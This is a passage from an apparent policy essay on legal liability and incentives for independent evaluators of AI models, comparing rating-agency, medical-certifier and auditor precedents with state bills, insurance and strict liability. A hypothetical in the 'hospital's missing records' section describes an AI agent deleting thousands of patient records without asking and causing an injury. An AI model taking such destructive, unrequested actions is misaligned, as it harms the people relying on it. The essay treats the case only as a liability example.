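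Evaluators' refusal to accept liability would be even more effective in AI than in the bond market. The bond market could carry on with ratings kept out of the prospectus, but a developer that must have an assessment can't comply if no one will do it. Before making independent verification organisations (IVOs) liable, a legislature would need to make sure that enough of them would accept the terms.

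Dodd-Frank also made it easier for investors to sue credit rating agencies for fraud and gave the SEC more power to punish them. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that the agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings after the Act and issued more false warnings, which are speculative ratings for bonds that don't default within a year. Bond and share prices also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that investors learned less from them.

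Greater honesty alone doesn't explain the lower ratings, because more accurate ratings should have produced fewer false warnings, and these didn't. The paper's proposed explanation is that the agencies were protecting their reputations. An agency gets more blame for missing a default than for rating a borrower too low, so it can protect itself by lowering everyone's ratings. An AI evaluator could do the same by attaching a long list of possible dangers to every report, which would make it harder for developers and courts to tell which warnings were serious.

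This is good evidence that legal pressure can make evaluators defensive, but it isn't a clean test of liability for carelessness. The agencies had avoided liability under section 11, and they were also recovering from the humiliation of the financial crisis during the period studied. The study covers corporate bonds, not the mortgage securities on which the agencies' ratings had performed worst. Ed deHaan found in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (2017) that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis on several measures.

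### Did it matter who paid for the ratings?

The evidence that payment affects ratings is stronger. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase came mainly in bonds that were likely to bring larger fees or had lower credit quality, where the agency had most to gain from leniency.

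Competition doesn't seem to have improved credit ratings. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch, the third large agency, gained market share, the other two gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. If AI evaluators were liable for their errors but developers still chose and paid them, the evaluators would therefore have to weigh a lawsuit that may never come against a fee they receive every year.

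### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. It secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP collapsed. Its insurance covered only women treated in France. Many victims therefore sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, the German certifier that had approved PIP's quality system.

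European law required a certifier's approval before PIP could sell the implants. TÜV Rheinland, the certifier, had to assess the company's quality system, examine its design documents and inspect it periodically. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance warning. It never examined the company's business records or ordered tests on the implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company wasn't using the approved gel. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the European Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records. But if a certifier had evidence that a device might not meet the rules, it had to take all necessary steps to find out. Judge Cote treated red flags similarly in the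 WorldCom case.

The European court also held that certification exists partly to protect patients, but left each country to decide when patients can claim damages. Schmitt lost in Germany because the certifier had no sign of the fraud. In another case in 2020, Germany's highest civil court accepted that certifiers can be liable to patients if they breach their duties.

French courts disagreed for years about whether the certifier TÜV Rheinland was liable. A court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, an appeals court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris appeals court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. An AI evaluator whose report covered a model sold worldwide could face the same uncertainty, which would make its liability hard for an insurer to price.

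The courts were partly arguing about certifiers' duties, which the rules had defined poorly. A certifier that warns a company before every visit and looks only at the records it is shown will probably miss a deliberate fraud. European regulators responded by requiring surprise inspections, now at least once every five years. Certifiers already had to carry liability insurance unless their government covered the risk. Some certifiers left the market as the rules tightened. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for re-certifying older devices, partly because the remaining certifiers couldn't keep up.

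Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that followed the government's rules would have a complete defence to a claim of wilful misconduct. If those rules let developers prepare for every inspection, an IVO could follow them faithfully and still miss a developer's deception.

### How the law limits auditors' liability

Like evaluators, financial auditors earn small fees compared with the huge losses their mistakes can cause, and the law limits their liability without removing it. One way it does this is by limiting who can sue. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on a careless audit of a company that turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because auditors might otherwise owe money to an unlimited number of strangers. But it let the lender pursue a fraud claim, and held that very careless work could be evidence of fraud.

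Courts are more willing to protect strangers from physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corporation* (1969), a woman slipped while wearing new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal of approval. A California appeals court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation. But she had relied on the seal when she bought the shoes, and a stranger hurt in an AI-assisted cyberattack could not claim to have relied on an evaluation.

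Other laws limit how much an auditor pays. Germany capped an auditor's liability to a listed client at €4m for negligence when EY was auditing Wirecard. After the Wirecard scandal, it raised the cap to €16m and removed it for gross negligence. Britain lets a company and its auditor agree a limit if shareholders approve, but a court can raise the limit if it isn't fair and reasonable.

The United States reduced auditors' liability in 1995. In most federal securities cases, an auditor that didn't knowingly break the law now pays only its own share of the losses, instead of potentially paying all of them. *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) examined companies that went bankrupt before and after the change. Auditors were less likely after the change to have warned that the company might not survive. Other things changed in those years too, but the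 result fits the worry that evaluators speak up less when they face less liability for staying silent.

Together with the ratings study, this suggests that liability affects how evaluators report as well as how hard they look for problems. Auditors gave fewer warnings when their liability fell, and rating agencies gave more false warnings when theirs rose. Neither result shows what level of liability is best.

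### How much liability would make an evaluator careful?

The earlier worked example gives a rough idea. A model had a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $200m of harm. A thorough evaluation cost $3m and missed 20% of such flaws, while a lax one cost $0.5m and missed 90%. If the evaluator charges the same fee for either, it saves $2.5m by being lax.

A lax evaluation leaves a 9% chance of an undetected flaw. If the evaluator must pay D whenever its carelessness leads to harm, being thorough is cheaper when

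9% × D > $2.5m

so D must be above about $28m. That is far less than the $200m of harm, and it is within the range that specialist insurers offer. If only half the victims of a careless evaluation could win in court, D would have to be about $56m. A thorough evaluator would owe nothing, because it wasn't careless. Insurance would preserve this incentive only if the insurer charged lax evaluators more or made them pay part of each claim.

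A cap on damages therefore need not make an evaluator careless. Unlimited liability might add nothing, because an uninsured company worth $20m can't pay more than $20m however large the judgment. But a cap far below $28m, like Germany's old €4m limit, would be too low to keep the evaluator careful in this example.

The same approach fails for very rare disasters. If the chance of a flaw were 0.1% instead of 10%, a lax evaluation would leave a 0.09% chance of an undetected flaw, and D would have to exceed about $2.8bn. No likely IVO could pay that. Weil concedes that insurers would have the same problem and, in the most extreme cases, no more at stake than a paid auditor.

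The FRONTIER Act's immunity may therefore weaken incentives less than it first appears, since it applies only to disasters that an IVO probably couldn't pay for. But it also removes the claim in a $1.5bn accident, where $50m from an insured evaluator would give the victims some help, and the bill puts no financial penalty in its place. If a regulator re-checked one evaluation in five and could recognise a lax one, a fine of more than $12.5m would make thorough work cheaper than lax work in this example, even if the disaster never happened.

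## Which designs would reward thorough testing, and what are the alternatives to a shield?

A safe harbour is most likely to reward thorough testing if it gives a modest benefit, covers only risks an evaluator has tested, and ends when the developer ignores a warning. These limits make the protection less valuable to developers, so fewer would volunteer for it. Compulsory evaluation, compulsory insurance and strict liability could all encourage testing without taking legal claims away from injured people. But the fines in state audit laws are low, and insurers don't want to sell much of this insurance.

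### How strong should the protection be?

Complete immunity gives a developer the largest reward for passing an evaluation and the least reason to keep looking for faults afterwards. A legislature could compromise by halving the damages owed by a developer that passes. In the earlier worked example, a developer with no shield would buy a thorough evaluation if it expected to pay for more than 21.25% of the harm it caused. Immunity would lower that threshold to 17%, and halving damages would lower it to about 19%.

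Halving damages also preserves some of the developer's reason to monitor the model after release. In the same example, a fully liable developer would pay for monitoring if it expected to bear more than 27.5% of the harm. With halved damages that threshold rises to 55%, and an immune developer would never pay. However, victims would recover only half of what they would otherwise have received.

A rebuttable presumption reduces the developer's chance of losing, but not the amount it owes if it loses. Victims with good evidence can still recover their full damages. The developer may still face a long trial about how careful it was, and avoiding such a trial is much of the reason it wants a safe harbour.

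### Which harms should it cover?

Connecticut lets a developer use its verification in court only for harms within the scope the state has approved. This gives the developer a reason to have more risks tested, because each one adds to its protection. But lawyers will argue about which harms a tested risk includes. For example, an evaluator that checked whether an agent leaks medical records may not have checked whether it deletes them.

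A scheme with too narrow a scope may achieve very little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

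Dean Ball is open to ending his proposed shield above a certain amount of damage, such as $500m. The developer would then still have a reason to prevent the worst accidents. But with a strict cut-off, it would owe nothing for an accident costing $490m and could owe the full amount for one costing $510m, so the two sides would spend a lot of money arguing about the estimate of the damage. Making the developer pay only the amount above the threshold would be better, though victims would still bear the first $500m.

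Illinois's SB 3444 protects developers only from liability for very large harms. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), these include the use of AI to develop biological or nuclear weapons. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose, so the bill further weakens the incentive to prevent the accidents the public most wants prevented. Supporters could argue that, without this protection, one enormous judgment would bankrupt a useful company.

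A per-incident threshold also misses harm that builds up slowly. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice to thousands of people may never cause a single $500m accident, so its developer would keep the shield no matter how many people the chatbot hurt.

### When should a developer lose it?

Taking protection away from a developer that lied to its evaluator is easy to justify, but a developer that learns of a fault and does nothing is a harder case. If it loses protection only for faults it knew about, it has a reason not to look for them. If it also loses protection for faults it should have known about, victims have to prove something close to ordinary negligence, as they would without the shield, so the shield gives the developer very little protection.

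One solution is to require the developer to log every credible report of a fault and send the serious ones to its evaluator within a few days. The developer would lose protection for any fault it failed to pass on or correct. Environmental regulators already set similar deadlines for companies that report their own violations. However, a developer worried about losing protection would send its evaluator many trivial reports to read.

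Connecticut's rule covers part of this problem. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) says that a developer can't use its verification as evidence if the developer was reckless, misled the evaluator, or failed to make a correction the evaluator required. The analysis describes an April version of the bill, and it states this limit more plainly than the enacted text does.

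A certificate also has to end when it goes out of date or the evaluator turns out to be incompetent. Officials may hesitate to revoke an evaluator's licence if all its clients would immediately lose protection. Giving those clients 90 days to find a new evaluator would make revocation easier, but it would also give developers less reason to avoid a lax evaluator. The government could reduce this problem by giving the 90 days only to developers that pass a quick re-check.

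### Who should evaluate, and who should see the results?

Auditors in the Gujarat experiment became much more honest when someone other than the audited firm assigned them, paid them and re-checked their work. Under the same arrangement for AI, however, an evaluator might know little about the developer's systems, and the developer would have to trust it with valuable secrets. A regulator could offer three names and let the developer reject one, which would still stop the developer from hiring the most lenient evaluator. A common fund like the one Tech Policy Press proposes could pay the evaluator.

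California is considering whether evaluators should work inside AI companies. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on this and on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit. Embedded evaluators could learn about updates and complaints as they happen, but they would also spend every day with the people whose work they were judging.

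Random re-checks work differently when there are few companies to check. If five developers are large enough to need an evaluation each year, re-checking one evaluation in five means one re-check a year, and a developer might go many years without one. It would be better to repeat a random part of every evaluation, chosen after the evaluator has finished. This would need a regulator with its own technical staff, or a second evaluator that doesn't hope to work for the same developer.

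Publishing the full results would let other experts spot weak evaluations and help victims find out what the developer knew, but it could also teach criminals how to get round a model's safeguards. A reasonable compromise is to publish the scope, methods, time spent and main results immediately, give the regulator the full results, and publish the details of a fault after the developer has fixed it.

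Illinois's compulsory audit law falls short of this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the bill was signed, requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The California Assembly committee said state officials could read the full report, but DLA Piper (2026) finds that the law gives no state body an explicit right to an unredacted copy. Officials may therefore have no easy way to check whether a developer has redacted the most damaging findings.

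### The hospital's missing records

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to merge duplicate patient records. An evaluator certified the agent in March after testing, among other things, whether it damaged customers' data. In June the developer prepared an update that let the agent delete files without asking. A clinic that tried the update early complained that the agent had deleted records it should have kept. The developer logged the complaint and released the update anyway.

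Two weeks later the agent deleted thousands of the hospital's records, which cost $6m to restore. One patient's allergy warning had disappeared, so she received the wrong drug and suffered an injury, with damages of $2m.

CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and that other leading developers offer comparable terms. If the hospital had signed such a contract and paid $0.5m in that period, the developer's liability to the hospital would be limited to $0.5m. The limit wouldn't apply to the patient, because she didn't sign the contract.

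Suppose also that a jury with all the evidence would assign 70% of the blame for the patient's injury to the developer and 30% to the hospital, which kept poor backups. Each would pay only its own share. The court treats the lost records as property damage but doesn't treat the agent as a product, so the claims depend on negligence.

| Rule | Developer pays | Hospital bears | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|
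| Immunity for developers and users | $0 | $6m | $2m |
| Rebuttable presumption, if the complaint comes to light | $1.9m | $6.1m | $0 |
| Rebuttable presumption, if it doesn't | $0 | $6.6m | $1.4m |
| Connecticut's evidence rule | $1.9m, unless the verification sways the jury | $6.1m | $0 |
| No shield | $1.9m | $6.1m | $0 |

The immunity in the table is like the one in the first version of California's SB 813. The developer would have to show that its certificate was still valid, which would depend on whether the certifier required a new one after this kind of update. If it was valid, the developer would be immune even though it ignored the clinic's complaint, because it didn't intend the harm. The judge might dismiss the case before the patient's lawyers saw that complaint. The hospital would be slightly better off than with no shield, since it would lose $0.5m from the developer but avoid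 paying the patient $0.6m. Ball's narrower shield wouldn't apply, because nobody misused the agent.

A rebuttable presumption like the one in SB 813's second version would protect only the developer. The clinic's complaint would probably defeat the presumption, but if the complaint stayed hidden, the patient could collect only the hospital's $0.6m. Without other evidence of carelessness, she might well lose against the developer even if there were no shield. Ohio's bill would make her case much harder. She would need clear and convincing evidence that the developer had hidden a serious risk or done something worse, and showing that it logged a complaint without telling anyone might not be enough.

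Under Connecticut's rule, the patient would have to prove the same things as with no shield, but the jury could hear about the verification as well as the complaint. The developer's failure to act wouldn't necessarily make the verification inadmissible. The evaluator never required a correction, because nobody had told it about the problem, so to exclude the verification the patient's lawyers would have to show that the developer was reckless or had misled the evaluator. Requiring developers to forward serious complaints to the evaluator would fix this. If the court decided that lost data wasn't property damage, the developer couldn't use the verification against the hospital.

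The contract matters more to the hospital than the safe harbour does, because the hospital bears at least $6m under every rule. A legislature that gives some protection to developers who undergo evaluation could ask for something in return, such as giving up contractual limits on their liability for faults that someone had already warned them about.

### Compulsory evaluation without a shield

New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require outside evaluation without giving developers legal protection in return. Each large frontier developer would have to hire an outside verifier every year to report on whether it had followed its own safety framework. The verifier would also check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk were consistent with the verifier's findings. The bill contains no defence, presumption or immunity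 for the developer or the verifier.

Developers could choose their own verifiers, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other and payment didn't depend on the results. From 2029, they could use only state-accredited verifiers. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days, and officials could inspect the unredacted report, which improves on Illinois's law. The report would be exempt from public records requests, but a victim's lawyers could still ask a court to order the developer to hand it over.

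Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill on 15 May 2026. FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) shows that it went to a Senate committee that day, and it had gone no further by July. New York's legislature had already considered compulsory audits in the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports that legislators removed the audit requirement after it raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the removal to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

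Illinois is the only state to have enacted such a requirement. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that only the state attorney general can enforce the law and that annual audits don't begin until 2028. There is therefore no evidence yet on whether these audits make models safer.

Some developers expect to pay so little for the harm they cause that even immunity wouldn't persuade them to buy a thorough evaluation. The great advantage of a compulsory rule is that it reaches them too. But such a rule can also produce mere paperwork. New York's verifier, for example, would report on whether the framework needed more detail, but not on whether it was good enough.

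The fines are also small. Illinois's law and New York's bill both cap fines at $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, and both apply to developers with annual revenue above $500m. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit may cost $1m or more. Skipping the first audit might therefore cost a developer no more than doing it. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, is much tougher. It treats each day of a violation as a separate violation, so a developer that delayed its yearly compliance audit by 100 days could owe up to $100m.

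### Compulsory insurance

Weil prefers compulsory insurance to evaluators paid by developers. The insurer would decide how risky a developer was and charge accordingly. It would have a good reason to insist on thorough testing because its own money would be at stake.

There are good precedents for this. CSIS notes that Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and that insurers later funded the institute whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. An insurer may even care more about safety than its customers do. A post by LawAI, the institute where Weil is a fellow, gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gets nothing for the protection this gives the neighbours, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every fire it prevents. The argument is sound, though the post's author works for an AI insurance company and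 so has an interest in the conclusion.

The most obvious objection is that insurers are trying to leave the market. Most of the exclusions they have asked regulators to approve concern ordinary businesses that use AI, but AI developers can't buy enough cover either, according to CSIS. An insurer normally relies on its customers having accidents at different times, but one fault in a popular model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Insurers also can't easily see how a customer uses AI, so they can't tell careful customers from careless ones. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* adds that nobody has good enough models of the risks from frontier AI to set sensible prices.

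An insurer's interest in testing also depends on how much it might have to pay. Suppose that in the worked example the insurer had promised to pay up to $50m, about the most that specialist AI insurers offer. A thorough evaluation would cut the chance of an undetected flaw from 10% to 2%, reducing the insurer's expected payments from $5m to $1m. The $4m saving is more than the $3.4m the evaluation and repairs would cost, so the insurer could afford to pay for them itself. If it had promised only $25m, it would save $2m and might not insist on the evaluation.

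Other proposals try to raise more money:

- Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme that would charge developers a fee for each training run above a certain size. He recommends basing the fee on effective computing power, which is easier to measure than danger. A fee based only on that would charge a careless developer the same as a careful one.
- Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, written with Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes an insurer that the frontier developers would own together. It would enforce standards and review accidents. Each developer would help pay for the others' mistakes, so it would have a reason to complain about a reckless competitor. But a handful of companies can't spread a very large loss widely.
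- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that developers could issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments, and they would lose the money if a defined disaster happened. The money would definitely be there, but the contract would have to define an AI disaster before anyone had seen one.

CSIS wants the federal government to prepare to cover the largest losses itself, as it does for nuclear power. It also wants licensed evaluators, because insurers could use their reports to learn what they can't find out themselves. On this view, insurance depends on good evaluation and doesn't replace it.

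Compulsory insurance would work badly alongside a strong shield. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so if a certificate made the developer immune, the insurer would want the developer to get the certificate but would have little reason to care whether the model was safe.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models. Developers could not use a clean evaluation as a defence, or argue that the model acted on its own.

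The bill counts a harm as catastrophic if it involves 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1bn in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries can add up over 12 months and across all of one developer's models. The parents in the epilepsy case could therefore use the law only if someone showed that OpenAI's models had caused at least 99 other deaths within a year. They would keep their ordinary claims, because the bill adds to existing law without replacing it.

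If several developers contributed to the model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. A developer that released its model for anyone to download would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Hospitals and other businesses using the model would be exempt from the new liability, though people could still sue them for negligence.

Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the developer holds all the evidence. Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* argues that victims today must identify a well-established precaution the developer failed to take and prove that it would have prevented the harm. There may be no such precaution for a new kind of accident. Under strict liability, the developer would have to decide how much testing was worth paying for and would bear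 the cost if it chose badly.

Strict liability would also give developers less reason to fear their own test results. In a negligence case, a test report warning of a danger can prove that the developer was careless. If the developer is liable whether or not it was careless, the report matters much less, though it might still lead to punitive damages or help to prove that the model caused the harm.

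It wouldn't solve everything. Ramakrishnan argues that liability after the event is inadequate on its own, and in some ways perverse, because society depends on developers to discover and understand the risks. Ramakrishnan wants government or neutral experts to make sure that they do. A developer also can't pay more than it owns, so it would still have too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. And a careful developer could owe billions for something no available test would have found, which some people would call unfair and which might keep useful models off the market.

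The model bill would probably not help the hospital. Losing one hospital's records is unlikely to count as disrupting critical infrastructure, though losing those of a whole region might. If the hospital's loss did count, the developer could owe the full $8m, because the bill overrides contracts that limit liability for catastrophes.

A companion bill would help with smaller accidents. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) would treat frontier models as products, which would settle a disagreement among courts. The hospital's patient could then argue that the agent was defective without having to find the clinic's complaint.

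### Rewards outside court

Customers can reward a thorough evaluation without taking anything from victims. Miles Brundage, in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), suggests that large businesses may demand audits before they buy AI models. Transformer reports that smaller AI companies already buy insurance to win contracts with large customers, and that their insurers require certain safeguards.

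Governments could do the same by giving preference to evaluated models when they buy AI for hospitals, schools and offices. They could name the risks they want tested and reject shallow reports. A preference would cost taxpayers more if evaluated models were more expensive, and it could shut out small developers that can't afford an evaluation. It would also have little effect on developers that sell mainly to the public.

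However, customers mostly care about harm to themselves. A hospital wants to know whether an agent will delete its records, but has less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help someone attack a power station. Private demand is therefore likely to produce good evaluations of everyday reliability but poor ones of catastrophic risk.

Lower fines could also reward thorough testing, but only if the fines are large. If Illinois cut a $1m fine by 75% for a developer that had paid for a more thorough audit than the law required, the developer would save $750,000, which might not cover the audit. The same discount on 100 days of fines under the FRONTIER Act would be worth up to $75m.

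The hospital could also protect itself through its contract. It could ask the developer to pass on other customers' complaints, let the hospital test each update on copied records first, and accept more liability for lost data. The developer might not agree. CSIS reports that even very large companies accept terms from frontier AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few of these developers to choose from.
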